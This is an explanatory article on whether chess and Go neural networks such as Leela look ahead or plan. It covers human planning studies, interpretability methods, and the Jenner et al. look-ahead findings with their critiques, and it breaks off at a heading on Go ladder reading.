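# Tactical look-ahead and long-range strategic plans in game-playing neural networks

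## What are tactics, strategy and plans, and how are game-playing networks studied?

The strongest programs for chess and Go choose their moves with the help of a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, a forecast of the result, or both. In many of these programs, the network acquired its knowledge of chess or Go by training on games the program played against itself, rather than from programmers, so researchers have to investigate how the network represents that knowledge. In chess, they have found signs that one network represents moves a few turns into the future. In Go, they have found that a network can assess a long capturing sequence without playing it through. Human players look ahead too, but they also make slower plans. They may spend twenty moves working against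 one weak pawn, or bring pieces towards the enemy king long before any particular line of attack exists. Whether the findings about networks bear on such long-range plans is a separate question, and answering it requires defining the terms carefully.

### A knight sacrifice and a weak pawn

Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a position in which White has only one winning move. White puts a knight on g6, where a Black pawn can take it. Taking the knight is Black's only reply. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A ply is one move by one player, so this line is three plies long. If Black had another reply, or the rook could not reach h4, White would lose the knight for nothing.

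The minority attack is an example of a plan White can follow when no such blow is available. It arises in the Carlsbad structure, a common arrangement of pawns in which White has two pawns on the left-hand side of the board, on a2 and b2, and Black has three facing them, on a7, b7 and c6. White advances the smaller group against the larger one, which gives the plan its name. Pawns only move forwards and they capture diagonally, so a pawn diagonally behind another can guard it without tying up a more valuable piece. A typical order is rook to b1, pawn to b4, pawn to a4, pawn to b5, and then pawn takes pawn on c6. That is five White moves with four Black replies in between, or nine plies. On the tenth ply Black recaptures with the b-pawn. White has not won anything yet, but Black now has a pawn on c6 that no other pawn can defend, on a column where White's rooks can attack it. If Black instead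 takes the pawn when it reaches b5, Black's pawn on d5 loses its guard, so White still gets a weak pawn to attack, one column over.

A 1983 game between Yasser Seirawan and the former world champion Mikhail Tal shows how long the rest can take. Seirawan pushed his pawn to b4 on move 13. Tal countered at once with his a-pawn, and the players exchanged pawns and a pair of rooks on that side. Seirawan still pushed to b5. Tal then moved his c-pawn two squares, past the attacking pawn, and Seirawan captured it under the en passant rule. Tal still had a weak c-pawn after move 20, and he lost it on move 33, forty plies after the first push. Seirawan can hardly have calculated those forty plies at move 13. He had a goal, and he kept it when Tal's counterplay changed how he had to reach it.

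An attack on the king can also be a long-range plan. Early in most games each player castles, which moves the king behind a row of pawns on one side of the board. If both kings castle to the same side, a player who advances those pawns to attack the enemy king also exposes their own. If the kings castle to opposite sides, a player can attack without this risk, and the usual plan is to advance the g- and h-pawns (or the a- and b-pawns) toward the enemy king, force open a column, and bring the rooks to it. The opponent does the same on the other side. Which pawn to advance first and when to stop and defend depend on the opponent, but the target stays the same for fifteen moves or more.

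In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the opponent does. Early on, a player may let the opponent have a corner in exchange for a wall of stones facing the middle of the board. The wall surrounds almost nothing at that stage, but it provides what players call influence. Fifty moves later, it may help to trap a weak group of the opponent's stones or to surround territory in an area that was empty when the wall was built.

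### The terms

A tactic is a short, mostly forced sequence that wins material or the game. Strategy is the pursuit of lasting advantages whose benefit comes many moves later and does not depend on one exact sequence. A plan is a goal that guides a player's moves over many turns, even when the opponent's replies change. Chess writers make roughly these distinctions. Soltis (2019), in *Britannica*, equates tactics with combinations and describes strategy as "the making of long-range plans and goals". Many strategic moves are quiet moves, meaning they give no check, capture nothing and make no immediate threat.

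Plans and tactics overlap in practice, because plans tend to end in tactics. Leone, Petroni and colleagues (2012), in *The tell-tale heart*, asked players after their games which moves had involved setting a goal and which had involved working out variations. One player with the White pieces had decided to attack on the king's side and named a knight move from d2 to f3 as the first step toward f5. Later in the game, the same player reported calculating a specific line: knight to g7, king takes knight, queen gives check on f6, king steps back, and then three ways to continue. So we can't tell from a strong attacking move alone whether a plan or a calculation produced it.

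Researchers use "planning" in two senses. Leone and colleagues follow the chess convention, in which planning means setting a strategic aim and calculation means examining lines of play. They warn that research on problem solving often uses "planning" for what chess players call calculation. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) use it this way, defining planning as the mental simulation of candidate actions several steps into the future. A player who sees the mate on h4 is planning in their sense but calculating in the chess sense, and may have no strategic plan.

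"Planning" in a network can loosely mean either look-ahead or search. Look-ahead means using representations of particular future moves to choose the present one. Search means comparing several possible lines of play. A network that represented the rook's arrival on h4 while choosing the knight move would be looking ahead, even if it never compared that line with any other. The line it followed would be the principal variation, the best play for both sides from that position. Jenner and colleagues use "move" to mean ply, so their "third move" is White's second.

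Looking ahead along a forced line, representing a lasting feature of the position and holding a plan are three different findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A player can know that the pawn on c6 is weak without knowing what to do about it. That weakness is a static concept, which belongs to a single position, whereas a minority attack is a dynamic concept, which belongs to a sequence of positions. Even a network that represents the whole sequence might represent it only as something that tends to happen in such games, without using it to choose its moves.

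### How people plan at the board

Wilhelm Steinitz, world champion until 1894, gave an early systematic account of strategy. As Soltis summarises it, checkmate is the ultimate objective but not the first one, an attack is justified only when something has already upset the balance of the position, and a player upsets it by accumulating small advantages. Some of these, such as a better pawn structure, can last into the endgame. Steinitz's student Harry Nelson Pillsbury popularised the minority attack. In the 1920s, Aron Nimzowitsch supplied terms for positional ideas, including the outpost (a square where a piece can settle without a pawn driving it off) and prophylaxis (preventing the opponent's plans). Alexander Kotov's *Think Like a Grandmaster* described a procedure in which the player picks out candidate moves, then works through the tree of replies to each. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026)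 point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that such accounts mostly prescribed how a strong player should think rather than describing how players do think.

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, himself a tournament player, showed chess players unfamiliar positions and had them think aloud until they chose a move. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) compared how five grandmasters and five considerably weaker players, classed as experts, handled the same position. The deepest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 plies for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did. De Groot attributed the difference to experience. He argued that masters have learned a great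 many links between types of position and ways of playing them, including strategic plans, so the look of a position suggests a direction before they calculate much. William Chase and Herbert Simon later built on this with a theory that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, which bring promising moves to mind.

That comparison had only five players in each group, and later work has qualified it. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players and found that average depth fell from 5.0 plies among masters to 2.9 in the weakest of four groups, a difference of only about 0.6 of a ply for every 200 rating points. The masters' deepest lines averaged 9.1 plies, but the groups did not differ reliably on that measure. The single deepest line, 23 plies, came from a middling player who, Gobet suggests, did not know when to stop searching.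 The position may also have been too easy for masters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive Expert Decision Making*, used complex positions and found that strong masters searched far more and far deeper, with some values ten times those of earlier studies.

How far people look ahead depends on what the position demands. The masters' deepest lines in de Groot's position would be barely long enough to reach the point where a minority attack creates a weak pawn, and far too short to reach the point where that pawn is lost. Players who carry out the attack presumably recognise the pawn structure, know what usually comes of it, and calculate only the moves immediately ahead.

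Players also use plans in de Groot's transcripts. Euwe tended to deduce a plan from the features of the position and a move from the plan, and he kept a plan as long as he could once he had accepted it. Lodewijk Prins, and de Groot himself as a subject, kept switching plans. Each transcript covers the choice of only one move, however, so it cannot show how long a plan lasts over a game. Leone and colleagues collected reports on whole games. Across 25 games, players named 26 planning moves and 41 calculation moves, with 8 moves in both groups. The players were recalling fast games from memory, so the counts are probably low. Even so, the ratio fits what players say, that you form a plan once and then calculate repeatedly to carry it out.

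### How an AlphaZero-type program works

Most of the game-playing networks whose internals researchers have studied follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source chess program of the same type. These programs combine a neural network with a search algorithm that uses the network's outputs.

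The network has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head gives a forecast of the game's result, say from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Normally it does not, and runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. Starting from the current position, the search steps down a tree of possible moves, choosing at each branch the move with the highest score

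Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the lines already tried through that move, P is the move's policy probability, n is the number of visits to the move so far, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has so far neglected. When the search arrives at a position it has not met before, it runs the network there, notes the value, and adds that value to the averages of all the moves along the path. Then it starts again from the top. After some hundreds of rounds the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

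Training uses the search to improve the network. The program plays itself, and for each position in those games it stores how the visits were spread over the moves and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

in which z is the final result, v the value head's forecast, π the share of visits each move received and p the policy head's probability for it. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) If a knight sacrifice drew 480 of 800 visits, training pushes the policy head towards giving it 60 per cent. The better network makes for a better search, the better search supplies better targets, and the cycle repeats.

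These two targets reward different abilities. The policy head has to reproduce in one step a distribution that the search reached by trying hundreds of lines, so a network that could do some look-ahead internally would have an advantage. The value head has to predict a result that may be a hundred plies away, which rewards representing lasting features such as damaged pawns or an exposed king. The formula doesn't require the network to keep a goal from one move to the next, but the network could still learn to plan, since training often produces structure that the objective doesn't require.

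Most of the studies leave out the search and examine the network alone, in a single pass from input to output. With the tree search running, the program looks ahead because its programmers wrote code to make it do so, and there is nothing to discover. Jenner and colleagues use only Leela's policy network, which takes one position at a time as input and keeps no record of its earlier computations from one move to the next. Seirawan could remember at move 18 what he had meant to do at move 13, but a network of this kind would have to derive the same goal from the board again at each move.

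Leela's network is a transformer, the design that also underlies language models. It processes the board as 64 squares, much as a language model processes text as a series of words or word-pieces. Each square has its own list of numbers, called activations, which the network's 15 layers revise in turn. Units called attention heads move information between squares. At the end, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each move, using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because each square has its own activations, researchers can study what the network stores on a particular square, such as h4, at a particular layer.

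### Looking inside a network

A good move is poor evidence of how a player chose it, because it can come from calculation, from a plan, or from a habit that happens to fit the position. To tell these apart, researchers need to examine the network's computation, and they have a handful of methods for this. Most recent chess research has dealt with the choice of a move rather than with planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 projects from 2023 to 2026 and found 63 that dealt with choosing a move and only 17 that dealt with strategic planning. Of the 24 projects that involved neural or self-taught systems, six dealt with strategic planning.

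The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents a weak pawn on c6, a researcher runs thousands of positions through it, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe to predict from them alone whether the weak pawn is there, and tests it on positions it has not seen. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily read form, but not that the network uses it. The score also needs a baseline, because the input already contains the pawns' locations and a probe might do nearly as well on a network with random weights. A probe that predicts a future event, such as "White will push to b5 within ten plies", could also succeed merely because White usually makes that push in that structure. A low score is inconclusive too, since the network may represent the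 fact in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching tests which of a network's activations its output depends on. The researcher takes a position and a slightly altered copy of it, perhaps with one piece added or removed so that a winning sacrifice no longer works. While the network processes the original, the researcher replaces its activations at one place, for example square h4 in the tenth layer, with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the winning move falls sharply, that place held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues look for small changes to the board that have a large effect on the best move, because a drastic change would disturb activations almost everywhere and wouldn't show which ones matter for that move. They measure the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of one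 unit takes a move from 50 per cent to about 27.

Ablation, a cruder method than patching, removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, to see what changes. For instance, a researcher might zero the output of one attention head and check whether the network still finds the mate. Like patching, and unlike probing, ablation gives evidence about causes. But the component's output may never be zero in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the abnormal value itself. Neither ablation nor patching shows what the missing information was about. A researcher who finds that square h4 matters still has to show that it matters because the rook will later move there.

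The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations straight to the output head, skipping the remaining layers, to show which move the network would choose at that depth. In the mating position, the top move might be a safe one in the early layers and change to the knight sacrifice near the end. The output head was trained only on the last layer's activations, so its results for early layers can be unreliable.

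In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. For example, one could average the activations over positions where the Black king is exposed, subtract the average over positions where it is safe, add the difference to the activations for a new position, and see whether attacking moves become more probable. If they do, adding the direction is enough to cause the behaviour. The network might still never produce attacks that way without steering, and making attacking moves more probable on one turn is not the same as producing an attack that continues over the next fifteen.

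## How far ahead does a chess network look, and is it calculating?

A program that plays Leela's policy moves with no tree search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs though below the best humans. A person would have to calculate to play at that level, but a network might have learned so many typical positions that it can usually recognize the right move without calculating. Jenner and colleagues investigated which of these the network does, and their 2024 paper gave the first evidence that a strong chess network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the current one.

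### The network and the puzzles

The network Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), 768 activations for each square, and 360 attention heads, 24 in each of its 15 layers. The released version took the game's preceding positions as input along with the current one. They retrained it to use only the current position, which did not weaken its play, because they needed to alter positions and could not easily invent a matching history for each.

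*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* selected positions that should require more than shallow pattern matching. The paper started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed principal variation of at least three plies. It used Little Demon 2, a relative of Leela with only 390,000 parameters, as a stand-in for shallow pattern matching, and excluded any puzzle in which this small network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the solver's moves. Leela had to give at least 50 per cent to each of those moves. The small network also had to give at least 50 per cent to the opponent's first reply, because if the opponent had two sensible replies, there would be no single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, met all these criteria.

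The puzzles left after filtering are not typical of chess. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually because the opponent is capturing a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues found that their effects were generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest.

### Patching the square of a future move

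One of the puzzles is the knight sacrifice described earlier, in which the knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it, and the rook gives mate on h4. The network scores a move using the activations on the move's start and end squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the activations on h4 should affect whether the network chooses the knight move, even though the knight never goes to h4.

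They tested this with activation patching. The altered copy of each position had to differ in a way that mattered only to a player who follows the line. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the small network's, then picked the one that changed the small network's output least.

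The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, and patching it did the most damage in an early layer, where the difference between the two inputs had barely begun to affect the rest of the board. The most damaging square was h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers, where the network reads off the score for the knight move from g6.

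The same sequence appeared in the averages. In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers found which square had the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other than that square, the first ply's landing square and the altered square. Patching it cut the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

A fall of x in log odds multiplies the odds by e^−x, which is about 0.15 for a fall of 1.88. A move with a 50 per cent probability has odds of 1, so its odds drop to 0.15 and its probability to 13 per cent. A move with a 90 per cent probability has odds of 9, which drop to about 1.4, giving a probability of 58 per cent. A fall of 0.55 lowers a 50 per cent probability only to 37 per cent.

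The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the solver's squares. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much representation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the solver's first move look any worse. The effect of the solver's squares also varies between puzzles. Jenner said in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect at all. In others, a small intervention often cuts the probability of the best move from 50 or 60 per cent to about 10.

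### Attention heads that link the moves

If information about the rook move is stored on h4, the network has to move it to g6, where it scores the knight move. Each attention head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight sets how much information flows from one square to the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was for information moving from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time".

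They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight can matter this much when the network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, and when the first and second plies land on different squares, the other 4,095 weights matter more. L12H12 seems to mostly serve sacrifices and do something else in other positions.

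Other heads appear to work in the opposite direction and help the network assess what a piece will do once it arrives. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues found what they call piece-movement heads, which link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. They found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network represents a rook arriving on h4, the rook heads could spread the consequences, such as an attack along the h-file, to the other squares.

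To test this, they zeroed the weights carrying information out of the third ply's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that lands there. They kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles longer than three plies, where something remained to work out after the third. In 60 per cent of these, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the links in heads for other piece types, or from a random square, had little effect. These heads probably also do simpler work, such as registering which pieces currently attack which squares, so the result doesn't show that they exist for looking ahead.

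### Reading the third ply from the activations

To find out whether the activations identify the rook move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third ply will land, and modelled its form on the calculation L12H12 uses to compute its weights:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here t₁ is the square where the first ply lands, t₃ is the square where the third ply lands, and y is any candidate for t₃. The symbol h is the list of 768 activations on a square at the chosen layer. The learned matrices U and V each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe multiplies the 32 numbers for t₁ by the 32 for y, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The resulting score measures how well y fits as t₃, and the softmax function converts the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because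 it multiplies two sets of activations together. In the knight puzzle it starts from g6 and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe correctly predicted the landing square of the third ply 92 per cent of the time. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time, and random guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. The layout of the pieces therefore provides some information about the square, but most of the probe's success depends on what the trained network has computed.

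Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be hard to interpret, and that the causal experiments are less obviously about future moves. The ideal experiment would combine the two by editing the represented future move and checking whether the present move changes to match. The team tried removing the probe's direction from the activations. This often hurt the network's play, but so did other changes of similar size. They have no result showing that adding a direction makes the network switch to a different move.

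*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why that gap matters. It examined another chess transformer, a 270-million-parameter network that also plays without search. A probe could tell whether a piece was pinned, meaning that it could not leave its line without exposing its king. Shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluations. But a direction for a broader concept, a king and an enemy long-range piece standing on the same line, changed them more, and the recommended move rarely changed. The look-ahead results are stronger evidence, because Jenner and colleagues measured the odds of the move itself and compared the predicted square with 61 others. Still, they show only that damaging a particular place in the network makes the right move less likely, not that the network would choose differently if it represented a different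 future.

Other groups have since found similar signs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated all three analyses on puzzles the network gets wrong and found the same patterns, and the probe reached 79 per cent. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a different method on a newer Leela network and found look-ahead in a case study.

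### Five and seven plies

Many combinations run longer than three plies. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for the fifth and seventh plies in the same network, reusing the roughly 22,000 puzzles from the earlier study for the fifth and collecting about 2,200 new ones for the seventh.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each ply gets a digit for its landing square, and a square keeps its digit if a later ply lands there. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight lands on square 1 (g6), the pawn captures it there, and the rook lands on square 2 (h4). In a 123 puzzle, all three plies land on different squares. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures on the landing square of each of the solver's first two moves, and the solver's third move lands on a new square.

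The effect of patching depended heavily on the puzzle's label. Patching the fifth ply's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth ply captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz found the same order for the third ply, with 112 strongest, 123 weaker and 122 weakest. The seventh ply roughly followed this order. The strength of the effect therefore seems to depend much more on how a move relates to the two plies before it than on whether those are plies one and two or plies three and four. This is some evidence that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances.

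The evidence from attention heads is more mixed. L12H12 carries information to the first ply's square from the fifth ply's square in 11223 and 11234 puzzles, and weakly from the seventh's in a few of the longer types. L12H17 matters little in three-ply puzzles but carries information back from the third ply in some five-ply ones. L12H12 is more important when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 when it does not. No single head stands out in 122 or 123 puzzles. A general procedure for following a line would not obviously need separate components for checkmates and other wins, so these results fit better with a collection of partly specialised mechanisms, some of which work at more than one distance.

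The evidence that the network looks ahead to the seventh ply is weak. In 1123456 puzzles, patching that ply's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz places this near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The choice of puzzles may partly explain the weak results, because the stated filters for the seven-ply set checked that Leela gave at least 50 per cent to each of the first three plies, but not that it would find the fifth or seventh. Cruz's claim in the abstract that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead" therefore rests on a weak signal of the solver's fourth move in some types of puzzle.

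Probes also detected the opponent's moves, which patching had missed. In 12345 puzzles, they predicted both sides' landing squares with high accuracy, but they were less accurate on the fourth ply, an opponent's move, than on the fifth. Someone calculating the line in order would have to settle the fourth ply before reaching the fifth, so the network may not work through the line one ply at a time. The data could also explain the difference, since the original filter guaranteed an obvious reply only at the second ply.

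### One line or several

All the evidence so far concerns a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network searches, meaning whether it compares several lines. Jenner told Filan that two procedures would produce the same results. The network could start from a desirable future move, such as a mate, and prepare for it. Or it could take several candidate moves, represent a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to judge the candidates.

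Cruz looked for puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move had to lead to a reply and a follow-up to which the network gave at least 70 per cent. The solver's four landing squares had to be different, and the listed line could not end in mate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

Suppose line A starts with a knight move and line B with a rook move. Patching the landing square of B's third ply often made the network more likely to play A's first move, and patching A's had the same effect for B. Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third ply to the first within each line, but little between lines. So the network seems to represent follow-ups to two rival moves at once, with each follow-up supporting its own first move.

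This is weaker evidence of search than it may sound. The network's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's, even if the network never compares where the two lines lead. The samples were also small, between 36 and 111 puzzles for the types of line Cruz plotted.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network. They broke its computation into many features, each of which tends to respond to something specific, such as the squares an enemy rook covers. For each of the top two moves in a position, they found the 100 features whose removal most affected that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared only 7 per cent of their combined features, compared with 0.17 per cent for features picked at random. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2 per cent. They call this "parallel reasoning".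 The result shows that rival moves depend on mostly separate features, but those features could describe only the current position and not any future moves.

If the network compares the outcomes of different moves, the value head's forecast should reflect this. Jenner told Filan about an informal test of this on a few specially built positions where two different first moves each began a winning sequence. Interfering with one of the moves left the forecast high, but interfering with both made it collapse, by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is what one would expect if the network takes the better of two options. Jenner's team never turned the test into a proper experiment, mainly because they had no easy way to find many such puzzles.

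### Calculation or pattern recognition?

The most serious challenge to this interpretation came from p.b., a user of the online forum LessWrong, in the comments on the post where Jenner and colleagues announced their paper. The user accepted all of these measurements but argued that a network could learn patterns that span several moves without looking ahead at all.

In the knight sacrifice example, a network could learn over many games that knight to g6 tends to work when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to swing to the h-file. At first it would sometimes suggest the move when it fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a Black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 to block the check, or a Black knight on g2 that guards h4. It would end up with a detailed pattern that depends on whether a rook can safely land on h4, so patching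 h4 would ruin the network's choice, just as Jenner and colleagues found. On this view, the experiments show that the network has the relevant information but not how it got that information.

p.b. distinguishes the two methods by how they handle something new. Suppose the training games never included a bishop dropping back to block this mate. A network that played the moves through internally could still find the defence by combining what it knows about bishops and blocked checks. A network that had only stored the pattern would play the knight move and lose a knight.

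Jenner replied that there is a continuum between these cases. A network could learn the sacrifice only for those exact squares, for their mirror image too, for any capture on g6 that works because a pawn can't safely recapture, and so on up to a fully general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which work across a wide range of positions. p.b. answered that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some region of the continuum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the same measurements.

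p.b. also proposed an experiment. Train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but remove one mating pattern from the mate-prediction data while leaving it in the move data. A network that looks ahead should still predict those mates, because it can follow its own moves to the end. Jenner expected a narrow pattern to carry over and was less sure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back row. Much would depend on how much computation the two predictions share, so even a clear result would be open to argument.

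The test p.b. did run used the value head. If the network finds the first move of a mating combination because it has represented the mate, it should also predict a win. p.b. gathered 193,704 problems from the website of the German chess problem association Schwalbe. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those from ordinary games. After removing problems with unusual rules or faulty solutions, p.b. kept the 1,895 that had exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten full moves.

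The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and it solved deeper mates somewhat more often than shallow ones. When it found the first move of a mate, its average forecast was about a 40 per cent chance of winning, whatever the depth, compared with about 30 per cent when it missed. Even among solved problems, the forecast fell towards zero when White was far behind in material. A person who had seen the mate would be nearly certain of winning, whatever the material. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's success at puzzles, but allowed that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

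The forecasts are stronger evidence than the solving rate, because a network that had represented a forced mate and used it in its evaluation should not give White a 40 per cent chance. p.b. suggested that short mates tend to have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to create an effect. If so, deeper mates tend to have less surprising first moves, and the solving rate can't separate the effect of depth from that of surprise.

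Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. In many of them, the network may have picked a natural-looking first move without representing why the move wins. To exclude such lucky hits, Jenner's team had filtered out puzzles that the small network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that it biased the test against the network.

In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report value-head results for their own puzzles. Patching the third ply's square and cutting the look-ahead connections lowered the forecast of a win much as they lowered the odds of the right move, so in those puzzles information about the future move feeds into the evaluation. The two results are compatible if the network looks ahead in some positions and mostly guesses in composed problems. They don't settle whether the look-ahead in the first group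 counts as calculation, since a well-learned pattern could also inform both the move choice and the win forecast.

Two smaller observations favour p.b. Cruz built simple positions in which two different first moves each forced mate in two, and the network did not always choose either. Cruz found no such position among the four million Lichess puzzles and suggested that the network may never have met one in training. However, Lichess selects puzzles that have only one winning move, so the absence of such positions there is weak evidence about the training games. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give mate at once with the queen. The newer network gave that move 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing White's g2 pawn, which appears to have nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7 per cent. A player who checked each candidate by playing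 it through would not miss a mate in one because of that pawn.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner and colleagues also say they cannot describe the algorithm the network uses, that they chose unusually complex positions, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. Cruz says the work cannot determine whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching", and that the methods may miss effects spread over many components.

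It's fair to say that the network represents particular future moves in some forcing positions, and that its choice depends on those representations. "Calculating" suggests a procedure that works through unfamiliar lines and compares the resulting positions, and nobody has shown that the network has one. Even without one, the network could still resemble a human player in some respects. For example, p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, by recognising the whole three-ply pattern and checking that its conditions hold.

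### Seven plies beside a strategic plan

Seven plies are four moves by one player and three replies. In the minority attack, that is only enough for White to push the pawn to b5, three plies before Black's weak pawn appears and long before White wins it. Human players don't usually calculate that far either.

Even a network that looked twice as far ahead would face a different kind of problem in the minority attack than in the puzzles. In the puzzles, the opponent has one obvious reply, so the third ply has a definite destination square, and a researcher can train a probe to predict it. In the minority attack, Black usually has several reasonable replies, and White's later moves depend on which ones Black chooses. With only three replies at each turn, there are 27 possible lines over the first seven plies. In most of them, White aims to leave Black with a weak pawn and then attack it.

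Jenner told Filan that the look-ahead experiments test for specific moves the network is going to make, as opposed to "some generic type of thing that it might do". They could therefore miss a plan that the network represents as a general aim, such as weakening Black's pawns, with no particular sequence of moves attached.

The evidence for look-ahead is weakest in normal positions, where players make most of their strategic decisions. In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the filtered puzzles, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game.

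## What does ladder reading in Go networks show about looking ahead?

In the chess puzzles, the evidence for look-ahead faded at around seven plies. Go has a tactic called the ladder that can last about sixty plies, and some networks can judge without any tree search whether a ladder will work. But almost every move in a ladder is forced, so a player can read one to the end without a plan.

### Ladders and ladder breakers

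Go stones stay where the players put them unless the opponent captures them. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder starts when the attacker leaves a stone with one liberty. The defender can extend onto that point, which usually gives the enlarged group two liberties. The attacker then fills one, leaving the group with a single liberty again. If the attacker fills the correct liberty each time, the defender's stones run diagonally across the board in a staircase, with the attacker's stones on both sides. At the edge, the group can't gain another liberty, and the attacker captures it.

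A ladder breaker is a defending stone already in the staircase's path. When the running group connects to it, the group gains extra liberties and escapes, and the attacker is left with a long string of badly placed stones. Whether to start a ladder can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

The forum user xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders* that a ladder crossing the whole board takes about 60 plies to read. Beginners still learn to read ladders early, because the defender can only extend or give up the stones, and the attacker has one correct reply to each extension. A player can follow the diagonal by eye until it meets a stone or the edge. Reading a ladder takes more plies than a minority attack in chess but requires much less strategy.

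### One channel in Leela Zero

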